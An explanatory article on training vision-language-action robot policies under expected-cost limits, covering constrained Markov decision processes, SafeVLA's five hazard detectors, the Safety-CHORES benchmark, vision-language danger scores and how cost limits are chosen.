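# Training robots under explicit safety constraints: constrained Markov decision processes and SafeVLA

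## What it means to train a robot under a cost limit

Constrained reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a robot, or any other automatic controller, to do its task as well as possible while keeping the expected cost of its safety violations under a stated limit. The designer specifies a reward for completing the task and, separately, one or more costs for events to avoid, such as hitting furniture or knocking a glass off a table. The problem's mathematical form, the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), dates from the 1980s. In March 2025, a group at Peking University applied it to robot models that use camera images to follow natural-language instructions, and called the method SafeVLA.

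### Policies, rewards and two ways of learning

A robot's policy is the function, now usually a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to its next action. It runs in a loop. The camera delivers an image, the policy picks an action, the motors carry it out, and the camera captures the result in the next image. An episode is one attempt at a task, from a starting position to success, failure or a time limit, and a trajectory is the record of everything that happened during the episode.

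At each step the robot receives a number, the reward. In the simplest case this is 1 when the job is done and 0 otherwise. The sum of the rewards over an episode is the return. Most formulations discount later rewards by multiplying the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward at step 100 counts about 0.37 times as much as the same reward at the start. Discounting keeps the sum finite when episodes have no fixed end, and it favours finishing sooner.

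Most robot policies begin with imitation learning: people or scripted planners demonstrate the task, and training adjusts the network until it reproduces their actions. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, write the usual version, behaviour cloning, as minimising

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l)\Big],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$, $a_t$ the demonstrator's action, $o_{\le t}$ the observations so far and $l$ the instruction. In words, training raises the probability of whatever the demonstrator did. The formula has no term for consequences. An error of two centimetres in empty air and the same error beside a vase add the same amount to the loss.

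Reinforcement learning uses the consequences of a policy's actions, making those that led to higher returns more likely. Starting from nothing is slow, so robotics groups often train a policy by imitation first and then fine-tune it by reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning needs a great many attempts. In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note that each attempt on a real robot takes time, equipment, energy and often human effort for supervision and resets, and that a failure may break something. These demands are a reason to fine-tune in simulation. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned their policies in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished homes, for 15 million steps on the simpler tasks and 25 million on the hardest one. A physical robot taking one step a second would need almost six months of continuous operation to complete 15 million steps.

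These policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a natural-language instruction and output robot actions. In the typical design that Li and colleagues describe, a visual encoder turns the image into numerical features, a large language model combines those features with the words of the instruction, and an action decoder turns the result into motor commands. Developers train the first two parts on images and text from the internet, then fine-tune the whole model on robot demonstrations, often from the Open X-Embodiment collection, which holds about a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot. VLAs are attractive because they can often handle objects and phrasings that no demonstration covered. This breadth also makes safety harder to engineer by hand, because the designer no longer has a list of the rooms, objects and requests that the robot will meet.

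### The constrained Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a problem in which actions have delayed effects. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds costs and limits, and its full list of ingredients is short:

- $\mathcal{S}$, the states: everything about the situation that bears on what happens next, including the positions of the robot and of every object.
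- $\mathcal{A}$, the actions open to the robot.
- $\mathbb{P}(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$.
- $r$, the reward.
- $(c_i, b_i)$ for $i = 1, \dots, m$: cost functions, each with its own limit. A cost is a number charged when the robot breaks a safety rule, for instance 1 for each step with a collision.
- $\mu$, the distribution of starting states.
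- $\gamma$, the discount factor.

Each policy $\pi$ has an expected discounted cost of each kind,

$$J_{c_i}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_i(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

and an expected discounted return $J_r(\pi)$, which has the same form with the reward in place of the cost. The feasible set contains the policies that respect every limit:

$$\Pi_C = \{\pi : J_{c_i}(\pi) \le b_i \ \text{for all } i\}.$$

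The task is to find the best policy in that set:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_C} J_r(\pi).$$

The limits do their work first. They exclude every policy that costs too much, and no amount of extra reward brings one back. Among the policies that remain, only reward counts, so a policy at half the limit has no advantage over one exactly at it. If the limits are so tight that no policy meets them, the set is empty and the problem has no solution. (Papers write the limit as $b$ or $d$ and also call it the budget or threshold.)

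The limit applies to the discounted sum of costs, but the cumulative cost that Zhang and colleagues report is the undiscounted sum over an episode, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at step 200 adds 0.13 to the discounted sum and 1 to the undiscounted sum.

SafeVLA makes two changes to the textbook definition. The first is to add a set of instructions $\mathcal{L}$. The reward depends on the instruction, so finding a bed earns nothing when the instruction is to find a mug, but the costs are the same for every instruction. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) gave a reason for separating the two. A rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building, so a cost function should carry over between tasks better than a reward function does. This is a sensible default, but it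 doesn't suit every task. Touching a stove is normally a violation, for example, but someone may want the robot to turn the stove off.

The second change is to the policy's input. A real robot has no access to the true state, only to its camera images and joint readings. Zhang and colleagues therefore define the policy as $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid l, h_t)$, where $h_t$ is a window of recent observations and actions. If the robot drives past a chair and then turns, the chair may be missing from the current image, but the history gives the policy some evidence that it is there. The costs remain functions of the true state, which the simulator provides exactly. Training can thus penalize the policy for hitting things outside its view, and the policy doesn't need the true state when it runs on a robot.

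When training succeeds, the policy's expected cost stays at or below the limit. This expected cost is an average over the scenes, starting positions and instructions of the training distribution and over the policy's own random choices. A single episode can therefore go far over the limit, and a low average can hide a few severe episodes. The bound does not cover homes unlike those in training, and it does not apply during learning. Ray and colleagues note that the CMDP defines which policies are acceptable but does not by itself provide a way to explore safely, so a policy may break many simulated vases before it meets the limit. Tayal and Nambi (2026) call this enforcement soft in *ShieldVLA* and object that it does not indicate whether a particular trajectory can still stay safe.

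### Constraint, penalty and run-time filter

An older and simpler way to discourage violations is to penalize them in the reward. The designer picks a weight $\lambda$ and trains the policy on $r - \lambda c$, which is called reward shaping. A small made-up example shows how this differs from a constraint, though the two look similar.

Suppose a robot has three policies to choose from. The reckless one earns an expected reward of 0.90 at an expected cost of 5, the careful one earns 0.80 at a cost of 1, and the third stands still, with zero reward and zero cost. If the designer limits the expected cost to 2, the reckless policy is ruled out, and the careful one has the higher reward of the two that remain. If the designer instead subtracts $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward, training picks the careful policy only when $\lambda$ is between 0.025 and 0.8. Below that range it picks the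 reckless policy, and above it, standing still. The designer can't work out this range from the cost limit alone. Multiplying the task reward by ten would also change the range, but not the cost limit.

Ray and colleagues make the same complaint in general terms, arguing that no formula can convert a desired level of safety into the right weight before training. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post that accompanied their paper, illustrates the problem with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the fine is fixed and the fare is high enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly. Under a constraint, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate and training adjusts the fine until the car meets it. *SafeDojo* (2026), a later method for VLAs, bases its argument against fixed penalties on the same sensitivity to a hand-chosen weight.

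The contrast between a constraint and a fixed penalty is real but easy to overstate, because the common algorithms for CMDPs also subtract a weighted cost from the reward. In these algorithms the weight, called the Lagrange multiplier, rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it complies. A constraint also permits any cost up to the limit, so where more cost brings more reward, the optimal policy reaches the limit. If the robot in the example can choose between policies at random at the start of each episode, the best feasible behaviour is to be careful with probability 3/4 and reckless with probability 1/4, for an expected reward of 0.825 at an expected cost of exactly 2. No fixed weight singles out that mixture, because at a weight of 0.025 the two policies and all mixtures of them score equally, and at any other weight one policy alone scores best.

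A run-time filter acts while the robot is operating, instead of during training, and leaves the policy unchanged. *Safety with Agency* (2025), a study of driver assistance in motorsport, defines a safety filter as a supervisory scheme that monitors a system continuously and adjusts its planned actions when necessary to prevent catastrophic failure. *VLSA* (2025) describes AEGIS, a safety filter for VLAs. At each step, AEGIS solves a small optimisation problem to find the action closest to the VLA's proposal that satisfies a geometric safety condition. If the proposal already satisfies the condition, AEGIS leaves it unchanged. On SafeLIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks with added obstacles, AEGIS raised the collision avoidance rate from 18.7% for the unfiltered model to 77.9% when the arm was restricted to movements without rotation. With the full range of movements, the rate rose from 17.1% to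 68.9%.

A filter can enforce a rule at every step, which a bound on expected cost cannot, but only for obstacles as its sensors and geometric model represent them. *SafeDojo* argues that the precise geometry and camera calibration this requires are impractical in open-ended settings. *ActSafeGuard* (2026) adds that the policy is trained without the filter, so the filter's corrections can distort its behaviour and lower its task performance. A builder can combine constrained training with a filter, using the training to make unsafe proposals rare and the filter to catch some of the rest.

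### From queues to household robots

*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) traces the CMDP to work by Kallenberg in 1983 and Ross in 1985. The standard reference, Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), treats a single controller with several objectives, such as keeping delays and losses low and throughput high. The controller minimises one cost while keeping the others under their limits. Linear programming solves the problem exactly when the states are few enough to list and the transition probabilities are known, but neither condition holds for a robot with a camera.

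*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) applied the CMDP to neural-network policies. It presented the first general-purpose algorithm for training such policies that guarantees the constraints are nearly satisfied at every update, and tested it on simulated walking and running robots. Two years later, Ray and colleagues proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration. They also released Safety Gym, a suite whose benchmark has 18 simulated environments in which simple robots cross cluttered spaces. In their tests, the older Lagrangian approach, with its adjustable weight, did better than Constrained Policy Optimization. OpenAI described this as overturning a previous result in the field.

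The robots in Safety Gym did not use language and had only simple, fixed tasks. SafeVLA, which Zhang and colleagues published in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, applied the Lagrangian approach to VLAs. They call the full procedure, from writing the safety rules to testing the trained policy, the Integrated Safety Approach. They report that it led to much lower cumulative cost than fine-tuning the same kind of model for task reward alone.

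By 2026 SafeVLA had become the standard method that new work extended or tried to outperform. *SafeDojo* (June 2026) keeps the constraint but trains the policy in a learned video model, which predicts the results of the robot's actions, instead of a simulator. Tayal and Nambi (September 2026) still state the problem as a CMDP but drop the global trade-off between reward and cost. Their method trains for reward where a learned estimate indicates that the robot can still stay safe, and for recovery elsewhere. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tested whether scores from a general image-and-text model help constrained training, and found that they improved safety but did not anticipate violations. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) scores completed tasks and safety violations separately, using eight families of constraints. Despite its name, it is not SafeVLA's own test environment.

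## Specifying hazards as cost signals and training scenes

A CMDP takes its cost functions as given, so someone has to turn a household rule such as "do not knock over fragile things" into a program that outputs a number at every step. The programmer has to decide which objects count as fragile, how far a glass has to move before it counts as knocked over, whether the robot must have touched it, and at which step to assign the cost. Training also needs scenes with glasses where the robot might knock them over, because it can only reduce a cost that the policy sometimes incurs.

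### From a rule to a number

Zhang and colleagues write each rule as a safety predicate, a yes-or-no test that equals 1 when the robot breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. A step-level predicate needs only the current state and action. It is the product of three conditions, each equal to 1 if it holds and 0 otherwise:

$$\phi(s,a) = P_s(s) \cdot P_a(a) \cdot R(s,a).$$

Here $P_s$ is a condition on the state, $P_a$ is a condition on the action, and $R$ is the relation between them that creates the risk. For a lit stove, $P_s$ could hold when the stove is within reach, $P_a$ when the action moves the arm, and $R$ when that movement makes the arm touch the stove.

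A broken glass needs more than one step, because a glass on the floor may have been there when the robot arrived. A trajectory-level predicate therefore looks for a sequence of events at times $t_0, \dots, t_k$ within the trajectory $\tau$:

$$\psi(\tau) = 1 \iff \exists\, t_0,\dots,t_k:\ \Big(\bigwedge_{i=0}^{k} E_i(s_{t_i},a_{t_i})\Big) \land R_{\text{temporal}}.$$

Each $E_i$ is an event, and $R_{\text{temporal}}$ specifies how the events must follow from one another. For the glass, there could be three events: the glass stands upright beside a mug, the arm reaches for the mug, and the glass lies on the floor. $R_{\text{temporal}}$ requires the events to happen in that order and the reach to cause the fall.

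Breaking a step-level rule adds a cost of 1 at the step where it happens. Breaking a trajectory-level rule adds a cost of 1 at the last step of the violating stretch and none at the earlier steps. The total cost of a step is the sum over all the rules.

Trajectory-level rules don't quite fit the CMDP, whose costs depend only on the current state and action. The usual fix is to expand the state to include the history each rule depends on, such as a list of recently seen objects or the original position of each glass. A simulator can record this history exactly, but the policy has only its window of recent images.

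### SafeVLA's five detectors

SafeVLA has five rules, each with a short detection algorithm. The algorithms for corners and dangerous equipment work on single steps, and the other three work on trajectories. In several places, the algorithms are narrower or broader than the rules as worded.

The corner rule covers a robot that drives into a tight space and gets stuck or keeps hitting things. Its detector represents the floor plan as points and counts those the robot can reach, $N$, and those it can't, $M$, within a fixed radius of the robot. A step is a violation if the robot has collided and $N/M$ is at or below a threshold. Beside a long flat wall, about half of the circle is open floor, so the ratio is near 1. In a right-angled corner, only a quarter is open, so the ratio is about 1/3. The threshold determines whether scraping along an ordinary wall counts as a corner violation.

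A blind-spot violation is a collision with an object that the robot saw earlier but can't see now. The simulator keeps a queue of recently visible objects. When the robot hits something, the detector checks whether the object is in the queue and absent from the current images. A policy with a memory could have avoided such an object. The check excludes objects that never came into view, because no policy could have known about them.

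Taken literally, these two rules allow a robot to drive into a sofa in plain view in the middle of a room. This gap may be small in practice. Zhang and colleagues report that the five rules detected every direct wall collision and at least 95% of the incidents under each of four other rules devised after training, which suggests that the corner threshold is generous.

For fragile collections, the detector groups movable objects by position, using a breadth-first search with one threshold for density and another for the number of objects. It then selects the grouped objects whose status has changed and reports a violation if there is contact with any of them. The algorithm doesn't check fragility, so it can count a pile of paperbacks as a fragile collection and excludes a crystal vase standing alone. The pseudocode also has no exemption for the requested object, and without one, lifting a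 mug out of a group of mugs would itself be a violation.

The critical-point rule covers objects in precarious positions, such as a knife balanced on a table edge. To find them, the simulator gives every object a push of 0.2 N, roughly the weight of a 20-gram object, in a random direction. It runs the physics for a set number of frames, marks as unstable any object that moves more than a threshold distance, and puts everything back. A violation occurs when the status of an unstable object has changed. The algorithm doesn't require the robot to touch the object, so it can detect a knife that falls because the robot bumped the table. But a single random push can miss a knife that would fall only if pushed outwards, and it can flag a ball that would merely roll. On the project page of Zhang and colleagues, a robot that scatters billiard balls across the floor incurs several critical-point violations.

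An object counts as dangerous equipment if it is on a list that includes gas, handsaws, grenades and arrows. The detector reports a violation if the robot touches a listed object whose status has changed. The verbal rule forbids any interaction, but the algorithm as printed would not report a violation if the robot brushed against a bolted-down stove without moving it or switching it on. The list seems broad, since the project page counts pushing a picnic cooler as a violation.

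### One episode, step by step

Suppose the instruction is to find a mug and pick it up. The episode below is invented.

| Steps | What happens | Rule broken | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | The robot passes a floor lamp, then turns until the lamp is out of view | None | 0 |
| 8 | It reverses into the lamp | Blind spot | 1 |
| 9–13 | It drives into the gap between a wardrobe and a wall | None | 0 |
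| 14–17 | Four forward moves fail, each hitting the wardrobe | Corner, at every step | 4 |
| 18–25 | It backs out and drives to a shelf | None | 0 |
| 26 | The arm extends towards the mug, which stands among glasses | None yet | 0 |
| 27 | The gripper touches a glass at the edge of the shelf | None yet | 0 |
| 28 | The gripper pushes the glass off the shelf | Fragile collection and critical point | 2 |
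| 29–30 | The robot grasps the mug | None | 0 |

The episode is a success with a cumulative cost of 7. The wardrobe accounts for 4 of that, although it probably has no more than a scratch, because the robot incurs a cost at every step while it is stuck. If it had kept pushing until the 600-step cap, the cost of that one mistake would have been 587. The glass adds no cost while the arm touches it on the way to the mug. It adds cost only at step 28, where it is counted twice because two rules apply.

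Real runs follow the same pattern. In *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) independently ran SafeVLA checkpoints and compared ways of choosing among a policy's proposed actions. In one episode, the robot was told to navigate to an apple. The unmodified policy kept retrying failed forward moves and ended without reaching the apple, at a cost of 23. Replacing some of the retries with turns and backward moves got the robot to the apple at a cost of 11. A more cautious selection rule ended the episode early, near the difficult spot, at a cost of 3 but without reaching the apple.

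The lowest-cost episode of the three was thus a failure, and the averages show a similar trade-off. On 172 fetching tasks with a checkpoint optimised for task performance, the cautious rule reduced mean cost from 15.05 to 2.97, but success fell from 48.8% to 30.8% and episodes were 28% shorter. A robot that stops early has fewer steps in which to incur costs. Nguyen and colleagues also count violations separately from cost. The unmodified policy averaged 10.98 violations per episode on these tasks, below its mean cost of 15.05, which is consistent with a single incident breaking several rules.

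### Severity, blame and the instruction

SafeVLA assigns a cost of 1 to every violation, whether the robot bumps a door or drags a pitchfork across the room. Zhang and colleagues chose binary costs as a clear baseline, arguing that severity depends on context. For example, breaking glassware in a laboratory is worse than dropping a cup at home. Their framework could also use weighted costs. Their breakdown by rule gives some idea of the effect of equal weights by comparing SafeVLA with FLaRe, the same kind of model fine-tuned by reinforcement learning for task reward alone.

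| Rule | FLaRe, mean cost per episode | SafeVLA, mean cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Corner | 7.790 | 0.535 |
| Blind spot | 3.730 | 1.090 |
| Fragile collection | 0.250 | 0.025 |
| Critical point | 0.220 | 0.055 |
| Dangerous equipment | 0.020 | 0.065 |
| Total | 12.010 | 1.770 |

Corners and blind spots make up 96% of FLaRe's total cost, so training can reduce the cost most by teaching the robot to get stuck less and remember obstacles better. SafeVLA has a higher cost for dangerous equipment than FLaRe. Zhang and colleagues describe large reductions in every category, which is true relative to the imitation-trained model that both methods start from (0.218 for dangerous equipment) but not relative to FLaRe. These events are rare, and over 200 episodes there would be 13 contacts for SafeVLA and 4 for FLaRe, so the difference may be chance. However, a limit on the summed cost does allow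 such an increase, because fewer bumps can offset more contact with saws.

If contact with dangerous equipment counted 50 times as much as a bump, the totals would be 12.99 for FLaRe and 4.96 for SafeVLA, a reduction of 62% instead of 85%. But large weights on rare events make the estimate used in training noisy. With a weight of 50, one extra contact in 200 episodes moves the average by 0.25. A designer could instead set a separate limit for each rule, as the CMDP allows. The designer would then not have to decide how many bumps equal one saw contact, but would still need enough saw contacts to estimate their rate. *SafeVLA-Bench* reports both a binary result and a margin, which measures how far the robot was from the threshold. It requires each threshold to come from a physical reference, a safety standard, a hardware limit or an earlier benchmark, never from the behaviour of the policies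 under test.

The timing of a cost matters as well as its size. In the invented episode, the glass broke because the robot decided at step 26 to extend the arm along that line, but the cost arrives at step 28. The learning algorithm has to trace the cost back to that decision, a problem called credit assignment. This is easy across two steps but harder for a blind-spot collision, which may result from a turn made dozens of steps earlier. A designer could spread the cost over the whole violating stretch, but this would also penalise harmless moves within it. Putting the cost on the causal action would require the simulator to work out which action caused the violation. Zhang and colleagues assign the cost only to the final step to avoid building such guesses into the signal, and they name better credit assignment as a way to learn from fewer attempts. Tayal and Nambi use an even coarser signal,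 a single safe-or-unsafe bit per episode, and rely on a learned critic to locate the danger.

The costs are the same for every instruction, so a robot asked to fetch a handsaw can't succeed without incurring a cost. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this simplification. *SafeVLA-Bench* handles such conflicts with a registry that switches a rule on only where it reflects a real concern for the task and doesn't contradict the goal. *SafeDojo* makes the cost depend on the task by predicting it from imagined future images.

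The rules also leave out people. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a benchmark for manipulation, lists 13 hazard categories. Some are physical, including excessive force, heat, interference with a collaborator and steps done in the wrong order. Others arise from language, such as contradictory or malicious instructions, or from vision, such as poor lighting and blocked views. A policy can satisfy all five SafeVLA rules and still be unsafe in most of these respects.

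### Safety-CHORES and the effect of hazardous scenes

The SafeVLA policies are trained and tested in Safety-CHORES, an environment that runs in AI2-THOR, the simulator of furnished homes. The homes come from a set of 150,000 houses generated by ProcTHOR, a program that lays out and furnishes floor plans. The objects come from Objaverse, a library of 800,000 3D models, though users who follow the setup instructions that Zhang and colleagues published with their code download a processed set of just under 40,000. The houses are split 10 to 1 into training and test sets, so the policies are tested in homes they have never visited.

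In the first of three tasks, Safety-ObjNav, the robot searches several rooms for a named object and stops near it. In Safety-PickUp, it starts in front of a surface and picks up a named object. Safety-Fetch, the hardest, combines the two. The tests use 200, 171 and 172 scenes respectively, and episodes longer than 600 steps count as failures.

The simulated robot is a Stretch RE1, a wheeled base with an arm. It has two colour cameras with images of 384 by 224 pixels, one facing the direction of travel and the other the arm. At each step the policy picks one of 20 discrete actions:

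- move the base 20 cm forwards or backwards;
- turn the base by 6° or 30° in either direction;
- extend, retract, raise or lower the arm by 2 cm or 10 cm;
- rotate the gripper by 10° in either direction;
- pick up or put down an object;
- declare a subtask finished, or end the episode.

The policy can therefore control the length of a push but not its force. Two cameras at right angles also leave much of the room out of view, which helps explain why blind spots are so common.

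Zhang and colleagues describe their five hazards as features that appear or frequently occur in these generated scenes, so much of the variety comes from the number of scenes. *ForesightSafety-VLA* instead uses 66 scenarios composed by hand, many of which add a dangerous object or region to an ordinary task. A large collection of generated homes offers far more layouts, but rare hazards stay rare in it, as the dangerous-equipment figures show. Still, Safety-CHORES is clearly harsher than its predecessors. With the same detectors, several models often incurred more than twice as much cost there as on standard benchmarks such as iTHOR and ProcTHOR.

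To find out how much the scenes contribute to training, Zhang and colleagues ran the same constrained training in simplified one-room scenes without the hazards, then tested the resulting policy in the usual way. Its cumulative cost was 5.01, compared with 1.854 for the policy trained in the full scenes, and its success rate was 0.645, compared with 0.865. FLaRe with a fixed penalty on violations, trained in the full scenes, also did better than the constrained policy from the simplified scenes, with a cost of 4.755 and a success rate of 0.75.

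A plausible explanation is that a policy in an empty room rarely breaks a rule, so it meets the cost limit almost from the start, the Lagrange multiplier stays near zero, and training becomes ordinary training for reward. However, the experiment both removes the hazards and reduces the home to one room, while the test requires a search through several. A lack of practice with doorways could explain much of the lost success and perhaps some of the extra collisions. Training in multi-room homes without the hazards would have separated the two effects.

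### Costs from frozen vision-language models

SafeVLA's detectors rely on things that only a simulator provides: a map of reachable points, the identity of every visible object, a list of contacts, and the ability to nudge everything in the house and put it back. This works for training in simulation but is an obstacle to computing the cost on a physical robot, whether for further training or for monitoring. The selection rules that Nguyen and colleagues tested have the same problem, because their safety monitor reads collisions, costs and target distances from the simulator.

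One proposed substitute is CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. It turns a picture and a sentence into vectors whose similarity indicates how well they match. The similarity between a camera image and the sentence "the car is colliding with obstacles" could serve as a cost. This cost requires no list of contacts, and it might rise before the collision. CLIP stays frozen, meaning that robot training does not change its parameters.

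Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, published in June, tried this on simulated cars, not household robots. Their danger score is the average similarity of the current image to four captions about danger, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. They added it to the rule that updates the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta_1 (J_C - d) + \eta_2 (\bar c_{\text{vlm}} - \tau).$$

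The first term is the standard one, in which $J_C$ is the measured cost and $d = 25$ is the limit. In the new term, $\bar c_{\text{vlm}}$ is the danger score averaged over a batch of training steps and $\tau = 0.5$ is a threshold. This term was meant to raise the multiplier before collisions accumulate. A confidence weight reduces the influence of scores for images that match the safe and dangerous captions about equally well. CLIP also supplied a reward bonus for images that resembled captions about safe driving.

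On the hardest of three racing tracks, the standard Lagrangian method barely drove, with a return of 0.7 and a cost of 55.8. The reward bonus raised the return to 63.8 and lowered the cost to 40.7. Adding the danger score to the multiplier left the return at 63.8 and the cost at 40.2, a negligible change given the spread between runs. Adding the confidence weight as well reduced the cost to 22.5 and the return to 31.8, and four of five runs had costs below the limit.

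Tetteh and Fleming report that the multiplier rose faster with the danger score, and they say the score helps anticipate collisions. The update rule suggests that the score has only a modest effect. They set $\eta_1$ to 0.035 and $\eta_2$ to 0.01, so the danger term can add at most 0.005 to the multiplier per update, about as much as exceeding the cost limit by 0.14 would add. The update also happens between batches, so a high score can't make the car brake before the collision it is supposed to predict.

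They also tested the complete method in other simulators. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, the share of episodes with more than four times the permitted cost fell from 41% to 26% in medium traffic. The 95% interval for that reduction was 5 to 26 percentage points. The share rose from 30% to 35% in easy traffic and fell from 33% to 31% in hard traffic, but neither change was statistically clear. Replacing CLIP with Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model about 80 times larger, did not reduce cost on the racing track, and it lowered the return from 48.4 to 8.2. An alternative design, which added the danger score directly to the simulator's cost, led to more catastrophic episodes in one comparison than using no image-text model (20% against 13%).

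These experiments judge the score by the policy that results, so they don't show whether the score detects hazards. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) examined this in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, published in October, by scoring episodes from policies that had never received the score. They studied the confidence weight, which they compute from the difference between an image's similarity to four captions about safe driving and its similarity to four about danger. Across 130 collisions in 180 racing episodes, the weight was lower during the roughly twenty steps before contact than at comparable moments without a collision. The difference remained when they matched those moments for the distance and direction of the nearest hazard.

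So the score carries some information about coming collisions, but several controls suggest that this information is not about obstacles. The drop was largest when hazards were far away, at 1.37 standard deviations, and only 0.34 when they were near, with an interval that included zero. Rewriting the safe captions as negations hardly changed the drop, while captions about unrelated scenes reversed it. A score built only from what all eight captions share, a racing car on a track, kept 73% of the effect. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the score mainly measures how closely the image resembles that shared scene. Once a car begins to slide off its line, the image no longer resembles that scene, whether or not there is a barrier ahead.

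The similarity to the danger captions did not rise before contact, although Tetteh and Fleming had shown it rising several steps before the cost in one episode of their June paper. The similarity did rise with a larger version of CLIP, which separates the two groups of captions better, but they did not establish whether that version responds to hazards. The results also depended on the camera, with a clear drop only in the driver's view on the racing track and only in the overhead views in another environment, PointGoal1.

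They then trained new policies in hard MetaDrive traffic, where the confidence weight scaled a reward bonus but did not enter the cost. The rate of catastrophic episodes was 28.1% without an image-text model, 19.2% with the real confidence weight, and 17.6% with the weight fixed at 0.85 for every image. The difference between the real and fixed weights could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.71$), so a bonus that ignored the current image's confidence was enough to produce the observed gain. The experiment was too small to show that the two weights are equivalent.

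The October paper also casts some doubt on the earlier driving results. It reports that the MetaDrive evaluation code divides each scenario number by the number of configured scenarios and uses the remainder as the new scenario number. The June tests used scenarios 10,000 to 10,019 with 10,000 configured, which gives remainders of 0 to 19. If the same code ran in both studies, the tests on supposedly new traffic, including the drop from 41% to 26%, took place in training scenarios. The comparison between methods would still hold, but the tests would not support the claim that the gain carries over to new roads.

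Even a score that tracks danger may add little once training averages it over a batch. Suppose a designer adds $b$ times a visual score $u$ to the true cost $c$, and that for every policy the expected score is a linear function of the expected cost, $\mathbb{E}[u] = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}[c] + \beta$. If $1 + b\alpha$ is positive, requiring $\mathbb{E}[c + bu] \le d$ is the same as requiring

$$\mathbb{E}[c] \le \frac{d - b\beta}{1 + b\alpha}.$$

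The designer has then only changed the cost limit, and could have done so without rendering any images. Tetteh and Fleming prove this but do not test whether their own scores satisfy the linear condition.

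## Setting the cost limit

The cost functions define what counts as a violation, and the limit sets how much violation the designer will accept. SafeVLA sets the limit at 2.32 for object navigation, so a robot that does twenty jobs a day can accumulate a cost of about 46 every day and still comply. That total could come from 46 separate scrapes or from one long jam against a wardrobe.

### Twenty percent of the baseline

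Zhang and colleagues set the cost limit for each task at 20% of the cost at which FLaRe, trained for task reward alone, had converged. For object navigation, FLaRe converged at a cost of 11.5982, so the limit was 2.31964, the value in the example training command they published with their code.

Under this rule, a less safe baseline produces a looser limit. In the tests, FLaRe's mean cost was 7.076 for picking things up and 43.364 for fetching them, which would put the two limits near 1.4 and 8.7. The robot may therefore incur about six times as much cost per episode when fetching, because FLaRe did badly at that task and not because anyone decided that fetching justifies more unsafe behavior. The rule also largely determines the size of the safety gain that SafeVLA can later report.

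Still, a designer may not know whether a limit of 2 is strict or lax, because the scale of the cost depends on the detectors, the step cap and the length of each task. Setting the limit to a fraction of the baseline's cost at least ensures that it is lower than the cost reward-only training produces.

Zhang and colleagues also trained policies with the cost limit set to 10% and 50% of FLaRe's cost. They plot the results but describe only the direction of the trend in the text, so the ablation doesn't give exact figures for how much performance is lost as the limit tightens. Any policy that meets a tight limit also meets every looser one, so the best achievable reward can only stay the same or fall as the limit tightens.

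Tightening the cost limit reduces the return more in some tasks than in others. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured the trade-off between return and cost on eight simulated tasks, training policies with 25 fixed weights on cost and ten random seeds for each weight. They also trained policies at preset limits. In PointGoal1, where a simple robot drives to targets among hazards, lowering the limit from 25 to 10 cut the return from 22.8 to 6.6 under the standard multiplier update. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot hops forward under a speed limit, raising the limit from 25 to 400 left the return at 1,683 while the cost rose from 25 to 358. Two other ways of setting the multiplier did gain some return in Hopper, but the results varied widely between runs. Spoor and colleagues say that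 people often pick the limit arbitrarily, and they recommend testing each method at several limits, including some where the trade-off is steep and some where it is flat.

### Working back from tolerable harm

A designer could instead base the limit on how much harm is acceptable. Suppose a household will accept one accident a month among its breakables, and the robot does 600 jobs a month. The limit for that hazard is then 1/600, or about 0.0017 per episode, regardless of how any other policy behaves. SafeVLA's mean cost for fragile collections was 0.025 per episode, which would come to 15 accidents a month.

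Even if nothing goes wrong, it takes about 1,800 test episodes to conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1/600. Safety-CHORES has 200 test scenes for object navigation.

The weak point of this approach is the conversion from simulated contacts to real breakages, which is hard to estimate without letting a physical robot break things. The 20% rule needs no such conversion, so it suits comparisons between research methods, but a buyer can't use it to judge whether the robot is safe enough. *SafeVLA-Bench* bans thresholds taken from the policies under test, and that ban would exclude the 20% rule if it were applied to cost limits.

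### What an average leaves open

A robot has a mean cost of 2 if it incurs a cost of 2 in every episode, or if it incurs no cost in 95% of episodes and a cost of 40 in the other 5%. The standard multiplier update is the same in both cases, because it uses only the difference between the mean cost and the limit.

An early version of the SafeVLA paper began with a much stricter demand, that no trajectory should contain any violation. Zhang and colleagues called this infeasible to solve directly by reinforcement learning. They replaced it with a limit on the expected cost and described the limit as a way to regulate the probability that the constraints hold. It regulates that probability only loosely. If the expected cost is at most $b$, Markov's inequality guarantees that

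$$\Pr(C \ge k) \le \frac{b}{k},$$

where $C$ is the cost of an episode. With $b = 2.32$, up to 23% of episodes could cost 10 or more, and there is no guarantee at all about the share with at least one violation.

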